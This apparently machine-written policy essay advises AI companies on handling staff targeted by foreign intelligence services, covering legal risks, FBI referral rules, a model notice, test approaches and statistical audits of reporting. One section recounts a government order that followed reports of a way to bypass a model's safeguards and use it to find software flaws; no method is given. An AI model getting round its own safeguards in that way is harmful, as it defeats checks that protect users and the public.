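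An odd lunch invitation involves no felony. A threat may well be a felony, since it could amount to extortion or attempted economic espionage, but keeping quiet about it is not the active concealment that misprision requires. In *United States v. Ciambrone* (1984), a federal appeals court overturned the misprision conviction of a man who had told agents part of what he knew about a counterfeiting operation and withheld the rest. What he told them was true, so it did not mislead them.

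A company breaks the law if it deletes messages, alters an access log or tells an agent that nothing happened. California also punishes anyone who takes money or another reward in return for agreeing to conceal a crime, so a company that collects the $20,000 that a foreign officer paid an engineer should never agree to hide the payment from the police. People entrusted with national defence information have a stricter duty, and if they know that someone has stolen it, failing to tell a superior can be a felony.

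### What the company cannot promise

If an engineer confesses to selling training notes, a company's amnesty does not stop federal prosecutors from using the confession, or export regulators from fining the engineer.

Immigration officers can pursue a case that prosecutors decline. The government can deport a foreign citizen for activity that violates espionage or export-control law without first winning a criminal conviction. This applies to permanent residents as well as people on work visas.

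Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the company's stock-market filing warned investors of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Anthropic was describing possible government retaliation for its positions on AI policy, so the warning is not evidence that officials punish people who report spies. But after publishing it, the company can hardly tell foreign staff that giving their names to the government is harmless. Rahman also reports that the administration has proposed ending the 60-day grace period for foreign workers who lose their jobs. Without that period, a broken promise of employment would harm them much more.

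Talking to the FBI carries a separate risk, because a deliberate lie to a federal agent about something material is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the person is at home and not under oath. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), agents visited a union official and asked whether he had taken cash or gifts from a company whose workers the union represented. He falsely answered "no". The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and refused to make an exception for people who simply deny guilt.

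A frightened engineer could easily do the same. If an agent unexpectedly asks whether she has ever sent the officer anything, "no" may feel like the safe answer. She can decline to answer, or ask for a lawyer first. An honest mistake is not a crime, but she should correct it quickly because prosecutors may not believe it was honest.

The company must not try to reduce that risk by telling her to stay away from the FBI. Pressing an employee to withhold information about a possible federal crime can be obstruction of justice.

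### Whose lawyer is in the room

In 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the drug company Upjohn had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's lawyers questioned managers about the payments, and the tax authorities demanded their answers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protected what employees had told the company's lawyers to help the company get legal advice.

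Attorney-client privilege over an engineer's interview with the company's lawyers belongs to the company, so she cannot stop the company from waiving it and sharing what she said. The lawyers therefore begin with an "Upjohn warning", telling her that they represent only the company and that it may disclose what she says. The privilege protects only the conversation, so investigators can still ask her what she did.

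People can miss the warning or fail to take it in. In 2006 William Ruehle, chief financial officer of the chipmaker Broadcom, spoke to lawyers investigating the company's stock options, who had also represented him personally in related lawsuits. The lawyers said they had warned him, but he did not remember it, and the trial judge found that they had given no adequate warning. The judge barred prosecutors from using his statements. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2009 because Ruehle had known the lawyers would pass the information to outside auditors. The charges were later dismissed for other reasons.

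An engineer should therefore receive the warning in writing and keep a signed copy. The company could also promise not to waive privilege over her self-report without her consent, since Justice Department policy does not require companies to waive privilege to earn credit for cooperation. But the company would still have to hand over the facts about her, so the promise would protect her much less than it would protect the lawyer's notes.

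Lying to the company's lawyer is dangerous too. In 2004 former executives of the software company Computer Associates pleaded guilty to obstructing justice. They had done this partly by lying to the company's outside lawyers, knowing that the lawyers would repeat the lies to the government.

### How the Commerce Department overrode access

Anthropic received the Commerce Department letter that led it to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic complied with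 the order but called it a misunderstanding.

No employee had done anything to prompt the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) relays reports that another US company had alerted senior officials to the bypass. Fortune (2026) wrote that the order covered Anthropic's "own non-citizen employees", which is slightly too broad, since the order did not apply to permanent residents.

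Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company. According to Lawfare, this avoids the public consultation that a new rule would need. Commerce cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreign persons of every nationality.

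On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence but left Fable 5 restricted. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic's foreign staff therefore needed a licence for Mythos 5 for 14 days and for Fable 5 for 18 days.

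The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce had advised companies for years that remote access to software was not an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the underlying technology. But it accepts that access to the weights probably does count as a release. An order covering only foreign engineers who handle weights would have a firmer basis, and those engineers are among the most likely targets of a foreign intelligence service.

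Such an order could come again. Just Security notes that the June settlement covered only those two models and cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US laboratories from the most advanced models.

A company should promise access to models only "as far as the law allows". It can add that a government order will not affect anyone's pay or shares or count against them, and that the company will apply for a licence where one is available. It should also tell everyone affected why they lost access. Otherwise, an engineer who reported a recruiter on 10 June and lost access to two models on 12 June would naturally blame the report.

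### What NSPM-11 offers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed a week before the Anthropic letter, directs agencies to help willing AI companies. It gave the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with these companies. The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting personnel and better security for data centres.

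An intelligence agency might already know whether "William" on an encrypted app works for a foreign service. If it had warned the company about him, the engineer might never have answered.

The memorandum creates no enforceable rights and sets no specific limit on how agencies may use information a company shares about an employee during vetting. The FBI, which leads espionage investigations inside the United States, received the memorandum but is not among the agencies told to build the partnerships. Nobody appears to have reported publicly that the vetting help has begun.

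Before joining an information exchange with government agencies, a company should ask for written terms on who may see an employee's name and whether immigration officers can obtain it. If the agencies refuse to limit access to names, the company can still accept general warnings about recruiters without sharing its employees' names.

### The case for calling the FBI early

The FBI can compare a recruiter's phone number or alias with its other cases, and can warn targets at companies that wouldn't share personnel files with each other. It can also seek warrants and arrest people. Constantin writes that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, but former intelligence officers lose their access to government files when they leave.

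Early contact can also help the engineer. If prosecutors later examine her conduct, a full account she gave before anyone questioned her is good evidence that she meant no harm.

How much help she would get is less certain. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Prokerala reports that the Trump administration disbanded a strike force on technology theft that had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Justice Department announced a new task force on the misuse of advanced AI in November 2026, but it has had little time to show results.

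### The case against automatic referral

Some engineers will stay silent if every report goes to the FBI. The Bureau cannot guard someone's parents in another country, and the foreign intelligence service may guess who talked if agents act on the information. Agents may also want the engineer to keep the contact going, as a GE Aviation engineer did with the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun. That might be unbearable for someone whose relatives are within the officer's reach. Scientists who saw colleagues prosecuted under the China Initiative have another reason to distrust the process.

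The engineer in the earlier example, who wrote two paid articles, would report if the chance of dismissal were below 17%. If referral added a 5% chance of legal or visa trouble that would cost $2 million, the expected cost of reporting would rise by $100,000, and the highest chance of dismissal the engineer would accept would fall to 10%.

Referring everything would also send the FBI a lot of noise. In fiscal 2025, cleared contractors and universities filed more than 22,000 suspicious-contact reports, and the Pentagon's security agency identified about 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information. If the incidents came from those reports, only about one report in eight yielded a distinct incident.

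### Three rules for referral

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By default | Simple, fast and hard for managers to manipulate | Deters staff who fear the government |
| By consent | The employee keeps control | The company may sit on a serious theft |
| Above a threshold | Staff can predict which cases go to the FBI | People will argue about cases near the line |

Referral by consent can give the FBI as many cases as automatic referral. Suppose a foreign service approaches 100 employees, and 30 would tell the company if it referred every report, while 60 would if it asked for their consent first. If half of those 60 agree to referral, the FBI hears about 30 cases under either policy, but the company learns of 30 more under consent. In general, the FBI hears about at least as many cases under consent if the share of employees who agree is at least the number of reports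 under automatic referral divided by the number under consent (here, 30/60). Nobody has measured how many AI staff would report under either policy.

If every report required the employee's consent, an engineer who had copied model weights for a foreign state could veto a call to the FBI. The best rule for most companies is therefore to publish a short list of serious cases they will report without consent, and to report all others only with it. The list would cover cases where the law requires a report, where someone's life is in danger, or where weights or controlled technology have left the company or are about to.

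For reports below the threshold, someone with no power over the employee's career should ask for consent to share the report, because a request from a manager is hard to refuse. If the employee refuses, the company can still give the FBI the recruiter's name and methods, as long as these do not identify the employee. Cleared contractors have less choice about what they tell the government, and their staff should know this.

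### A notice to read first

The receiver would give the employee this text before hearing any details. A lawyer should adapt it to the company's contracts and the law where the employee works.

> 1. I work for the company and I am not your lawyer. You can see your own lawyer before telling me more, and the company will pay. Asking for a lawyer will not count against you, and today will count as the date of your report.
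> 2. The company will not punish you for reporting or for being a target. If you broke a rule, our amnesty policy may cover you. I can show you the policy, but I do not decide your case.
> 3. We cannot promise what the government will do. Our policy does not bind prosecutors, immigration officers or export regulators, and a government order could take away your access.
> 4. We will give your name to the government without your agreement only if the law requires it, if someone's life is in danger, or if model weights or controlled technology have left the company or are about to. The law [does / does not] require this company to report suspected espionage to the FBI. We will tell you first unless the law forbids it or telling you could help a theft succeed.
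> 5. Otherwise, we will ask you, and you can say no. We may pass on details of the person who contacted you if they do not identify you.
> 6. A court or agency may demand our records of this conversation. We will tell you if we are allowed to.
> 7. You may speak to the FBI or any other agency at any time, without telling us. You may also decline an interview or bring a lawyer. If you do speak, lying to a federal agent can be a crime even if you are not under oath.
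> 8. These people will learn your name inside the company: [list].
>
> *If a company lawyer is asking the questions:* I represent the company, not you. Privilege protects this conversation, but it belongs to the company. Subject to points 4 and 5, the company can share what you say without your permission.

In the earlier example, security officers visited an engineer's parents and demanded notes on the next training run. Suppose she is in the United States on an H-1B visa and the company does no classified work. She begins, "Someone has threatened my family." The receiver stops her, gives her the notice and asks only whether anyone is in immediate danger and whether anything has left the company. She answers no to both.

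On those facts, the company has no duty to notify anyone, because she has released no controlled technology, the state laws do not apply, and the officers did not ask for defence data. The security team limits exports from her account that day while she sees a lawyer.

Point 5 needs care because she has a phone number that one of the officers gave only to her parents. If the FBI asked a foreign partner about the number and the officer found out, he would know who had passed it on. The receiver therefore treats the number as identifying her and asks before sharing it. On the third day she agrees to meet the FBI with her lawyer, who explains beforehand that the Bureau cannot guarantee her visa or protect her parents.

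While preparing for the meeting, she remembers sending some unpublished slides to a former classmate a year earlier. She had not connected him with the officers. Her lawyer can check whether the slides contained controlled technology before she discusses them with anyone. If an agent asks what she has sent abroad, she must not answer "nothing". If the slides did contain controlled technology, the case meets the company's threshold and the company can refer her to the government without her consent.

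At a cleared contractor, the company might already have had to write to the FBI after hearing her first sentence. A notice that she first saw in the interview room would have come too late, so the company should publish it where staff can read it without asking for a copy.

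## How to tell whether staff are reporting

A company can easily count the reports it receives after publishing its promise, but the total depends both on how often foreign states approach staff and on how often staff tell the company. If reports rise from 12 to 18 in a year, foreign services may have become more active, or employees may have started to trust the promise. If reports drop to six, there may have been fewer approaches, or staff may be reporting fewer of them.

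### What the defence industry's figures show

The largest public set of such counts comes from the suspicious-contact reports that cleared contractors send to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). According to Prokerala, DCSA received more than 22,000 reports for fiscal 2025, down from about 32,000 in its previous annual report, while the incidents of foreign targeting it identified rose from more than 2,700 to about 2,900.

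Reports fell by roughly 31% while incidents rose by roughly 7%. Prokerala gives no reason. Security officers at the contractors may have screened out more weak cases before filing, which would fit the rise from about 8 to 13 incidents per hundred reports. But reluctant employees could produce the same pattern if they reported only the most alarming contacts.

Some of the change may be unrelated to employees' willingness to report. In the agency's previous report, résumés sent to cleared companies made up 28% of reported collection attempts, according to DCSA (2026). If personnel departments stopped forwarding doubtful job applications, the total could drop sharply even if engineers hid nothing. The agency published that finding in January 2026 and also began a campaign urging companies to encourage reporting. The campaign came too late to affect fiscal 2025, but it could raise later counts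 even if foreign services do nothing new.

Comparisons over longer periods are even less reliable. DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* for fiscal 2018 counts 6,026 reports from about 13,000 facilities. HSToday gives a total of nearly 24,000 for fiscal 2021, from slightly fewer facilities, and GovConExec's *DCSA Identifies Electronics, Software, C4 as Most Targeted US Technologies* gives more than 26,000 for fiscal 2022. But the 2018 figure covers only reports that the agency thought at least as likely as not to involve a real attempt, while the later totals seem to include everything contractors sent in.

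Officials also differ on how many reports matter. DVIDS, a military news service, reports that the agency considered 3,000 to 4,000 of about 32,000 reports serious. In Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, an agency official says 4,000 or 5,000 of 30,000 reports a year are credible.

These counts exclude contacts that nobody reported. DCSA acknowledged in the fiscal 2021 edition of *Targeting U.S. Technologies* that it could not estimate how much foreign targeting went unnoticed or unreported by contractors.

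### Estimating what staff don't report

A company can get some idea of how many approaches go unreported by sending its staff harmless imitations of a recruiter's message and counting how many they report. An offer of paid consultancy would be realistic, since DCSA listed expert outreach and employment-related approaches among the main foreign methods in September 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

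Suppose the company sends staff 50 test approaches and they report 30, or 60%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74% (the 95% range). If staff also report 12 real approaches that year, the company can divide 12 by 60% to estimate that about 20 took place. Dividing by 74% or 46% instead gives about 16 or 26.

That range is too narrow, because chance also affects how many real approaches staff report. Allowing for this widens it to roughly 13 to 30. The estimate also depends on all 12 reports being about real approaches. If four of the recruiters turn out to be genuine headhunters, the central estimate falls from 20 to about 13.

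The tests are most useful for interpreting a change in the number of real reports. If real reports rise to 18 the next year and staff report 90% of the tests, the number of approaches has probably stayed near 20 and reporting has improved. If staff report only 45% of the tests, the number of approaches may have doubled to 40. Fifty tests a year would detect a rise in the reporting rate from 60% to 90%, but the company would need roughly 150 to 170 to reliably detect a change of 15 percentage points.

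An employee who doesn't report a test approach wasn't necessarily afraid to, because many people will mistake a false consultancy for a real one. Whoever runs the tests should afterwards ask those who stayed silent whether they noticed anything odd. If 16 out of 20 didn't, those 16 need better examples of false recruiters, and a more generous promise of amnesty would barely help them.

### Why the rate doesn't apply to harder cases

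The tests measure how often staff report messages that carry little risk to report, so the 60% rate does not apply to threats or payments. If only 10% of threatened staff come forward, one report implies ten threats, not the one or two implied by a 60% rate. The company cannot ethically test how often staff report threats or payments, because it would have to frighten someone about her family or tempt her into a breach.

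The closest evidence comes from tests with simulated phishing, emails that imitate attempts to steal passwords or install harmful software. In its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the telecommunications company Verizon found that 20% of users reported the simulated email, but only 11% of those who clicked on it did. Some of them may never have realised their mistake, so embarrassment and fear explain only part of the difference. Still, most people who clicked didn't report the email, even though admitting to a wrong click is much less risky for an employee than admitting to having sold training notes.

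Reporting rates also depend on how recently staff had training. Verizon's 2025 edition put the rate at 21% for people trained within the previous 30 days, compared with a base rate of 5%. A company that tests its engineers the week after a security briefing will therefore overestimate their usual reporting rate.

For *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun gave more than 14,000 employees of one company a button for reporting suspicious emails and sent them simulated phishing over 15 months. The reports revealed new phishing campaigns quickly, and employees kept reporting throughout. But the short lessons shown to people who fell for a test did not make them more resistant, and may have made them more vulnerable. An AI company should therefore use test approaches to measure whether staff report, without assuming that the tests also train them.

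### The cost of deceiving staff

In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent its staff a phishing test disguised as an email about a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people responded and learned that they had failed. The company apologised after a public outcry.

Testing staff with a badly chosen fake approach could do more damage, because the company is asking the same employees to trust its promise about their jobs. An engineer who has replied to a fake consultant sent by her own security team may wonder whether the amnesty is also a trap. Tests can also make real approaches harder to handle if staff assume a strange message comes from the company and play along.

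The company can limit the harm with a few rules:

- It tells all staff that it runs tests, though not when.
- Elected staff representatives approve the messages, which never involve romance, threats or a real payment.
- A random draw chooses who receives a test, so that nobody is picked for their nationality.
- The exchange stops at the first reply, and the employee learns within a day that it was a test.
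- An outside contractor runs the tests and gives the company only totals, so that no manager can mark anyone down.

The receiver needs a sealed list of current tests, to avoid calling the FBI about one of the company's own messages. Sending the tests by email is also safer than using LinkedIn, whose terms forbid false profiles. If staff still object strongly, the company should drop the tests, because an uncertain estimate of how many messages go unreported is worth less than one threatened engineer's willingness to come forward.

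### Delays and anonymous surveys

Every report can include the date of the first contact, so the company can measure how long people wait to report, but the average delay can be misleading. Suppose five employees report after one, one, two, three and four days, and a new amnesty then brings in two people who had kept quiet for 200 days. The average rises from about two days to 59, although the company has learned about two cases it would otherwise have missed. The median, or middle value, rises only from two days to three. Publishing separate figures for recent and old contacts is clearer. None of these figures include people who never report.

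An anonymous survey can reach some employees who haven't reported an approach or threat. An outside firm could ask employees whether anyone has approached or threatened them in the past year, and whether they told the company. People with the most to hide may not believe the survey is anonymous, particularly at a company that monitors its own network.

Randomised response is a partial solution. Each employee privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether any one "yes" is true. If 530 of 1,000 employees answer "yes", about 500 did so because their coin landed heads. The other 30 are among the roughly 500 who told the truth, which implies a true rate of about 6%. But the coin adds so much noise that the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 12%. Narrowing it to two percentage points either side would take nearly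 10,000 employees, so the method suits only the largest companies.

Surveys work better for measuring what staff believe would happen if they reported, since every employee can answer. The company could describe an engineer who wrote two articles for a fake consultancy and ask how likely it would be to dismiss that person for reporting it. The engineer in the earlier example stays silent if the chance of dismissal seems higher than 17%. If the typical answer is 40%, the promise has failed, even if the company has never dismissed anyone who reported.

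### What happened to people who reported

An outcome audit follows each reporter for at least a year. An auditor from outside the company records whether the person still works there, what access they have, how their pay and ratings changed, and whether the company restored suspended access on the agreed date. The auditor then compares these outcomes with those of colleagues of similar grade and length of service who did not report.

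People who undergo security vetting want figures on how cases are resolved. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 contractors pressed DCSA to publish figures on how it resolves alerts from continuous vetting, the automated checks on people who hold clearances.

When few staff have reported, departure rates alone seldom prove retaliation. Suppose 10% of comparable staff leave each year, and three of 24 reporters have left. Three or more would leave by chance about 44% of the time. Six departures would be much more suspicious, because six or more would leave by chance only about 3% of the time. In either case, the auditor should read the file of everyone who left, including those who resigned, and speak to them if they agree.

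Differences by nationality are even harder to establish. If the company restricted access for six of 12 foreign reporters and two of 12 citizens, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The auditor should therefore exclude any restrictions that export controls required and compare similar cases in pairs. If two engineers reported the same kind of threat and could open the same files, but only one lost access, the company should be able to explain why.

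### Signs of failure

At a company that normally receives one report a month, three months without any would happen by chance about 5% of the time. If the silence began the week after a reporter lost her job, the company should assume that staff think she was dismissed for reporting. The company cannot discuss her case, but the outside auditor can examine it and tell staff whether the dismissal broke the promise. If it did, the company should pay her what it owes and offer her the job back. A general email about its commitment to openness would probably make things worse.

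Reports that come only from citizens are another bad sign. If 40% of staff are foreign nationals, and all staff are approached equally often and are equally willing to report, the chance that 12 reports in a row would come from citizens is about 0.2%. Foreign services may not choose their targets evenly, so the company should check whether foreign staff also report fewer of the test approaches. If they do, the remedies most likely to help are someone they trust more to receive reports, independent immigration advice, and published evidence that staff of every nationality kept their access after reporting.

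Too many trivial reports is a much smaller problem. At two hours each, 400 reports would occupy one person for less than half a year. The company can introduce a one-minute form for odd messages and reply the same day, with "no further action" where that is true. Telling staff to report only serious contacts would be a mistake, because they would have to judge what is serious.

Malicious accusations need more caution. An employee competing for a promotion could falsely claim that a colleague has been meeting foreign officials. Self-reports can also be staged, as the Chinese student's call to the state security hotline was. The company should count accusations against others separately from self-reports, and it should not restrict the accused person's access until someone has checked the basic facts, unless a theft may be under way. It should punish only deliberate lies, because people who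 fear discipline for an honest mistake will stop reporting anything they are unsure about.

### Publishing results without exposing anyone

Published totals can reveal who reported, even if they look harmless. If a company says it received 14 reports, 12 of them from citizens, colleagues can work out that two foreign employees reported, and in a small office they may guess who. Monthly figures are worse, because colleagues could link a single new report to someone whose permissions had just changed.

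The company should publish its figures once a year, at least six months after the period they cover ends, and give any number below ten only as "fewer than ten". It must also check that nobody can work out a hidden number by subtraction. Breakdowns by nationality may have to wait until several years of reports can be combined, though the auditor can state each year whether they found unequal treatment in the files. Descriptions of individual cases should leave out places, dates and family details.

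Staff will discount the figures if the company publishes them only in good years, so the company should list in advance what it will release. The list should include the number of employees it dismissed who had reported being approached or pressured, and the auditor's view of each dismissal.

Even a company that has never dismissed anyone for reporting needs time to show that reporting is safe. If none of 24 employees who reported lost their job, the true risk of dismissal could still be as high as about 12%. The engineer with two paid articles would accept a risk of up to 17%, so that record is good enough for her if the 24 included cases like hers. An employee who only received an odd lunch invitation may want the risk below 1%, which would take about 300 reports without a dismissal to show. Few AI companies will have that many, so most would need to pool their totals through an outside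 auditor.
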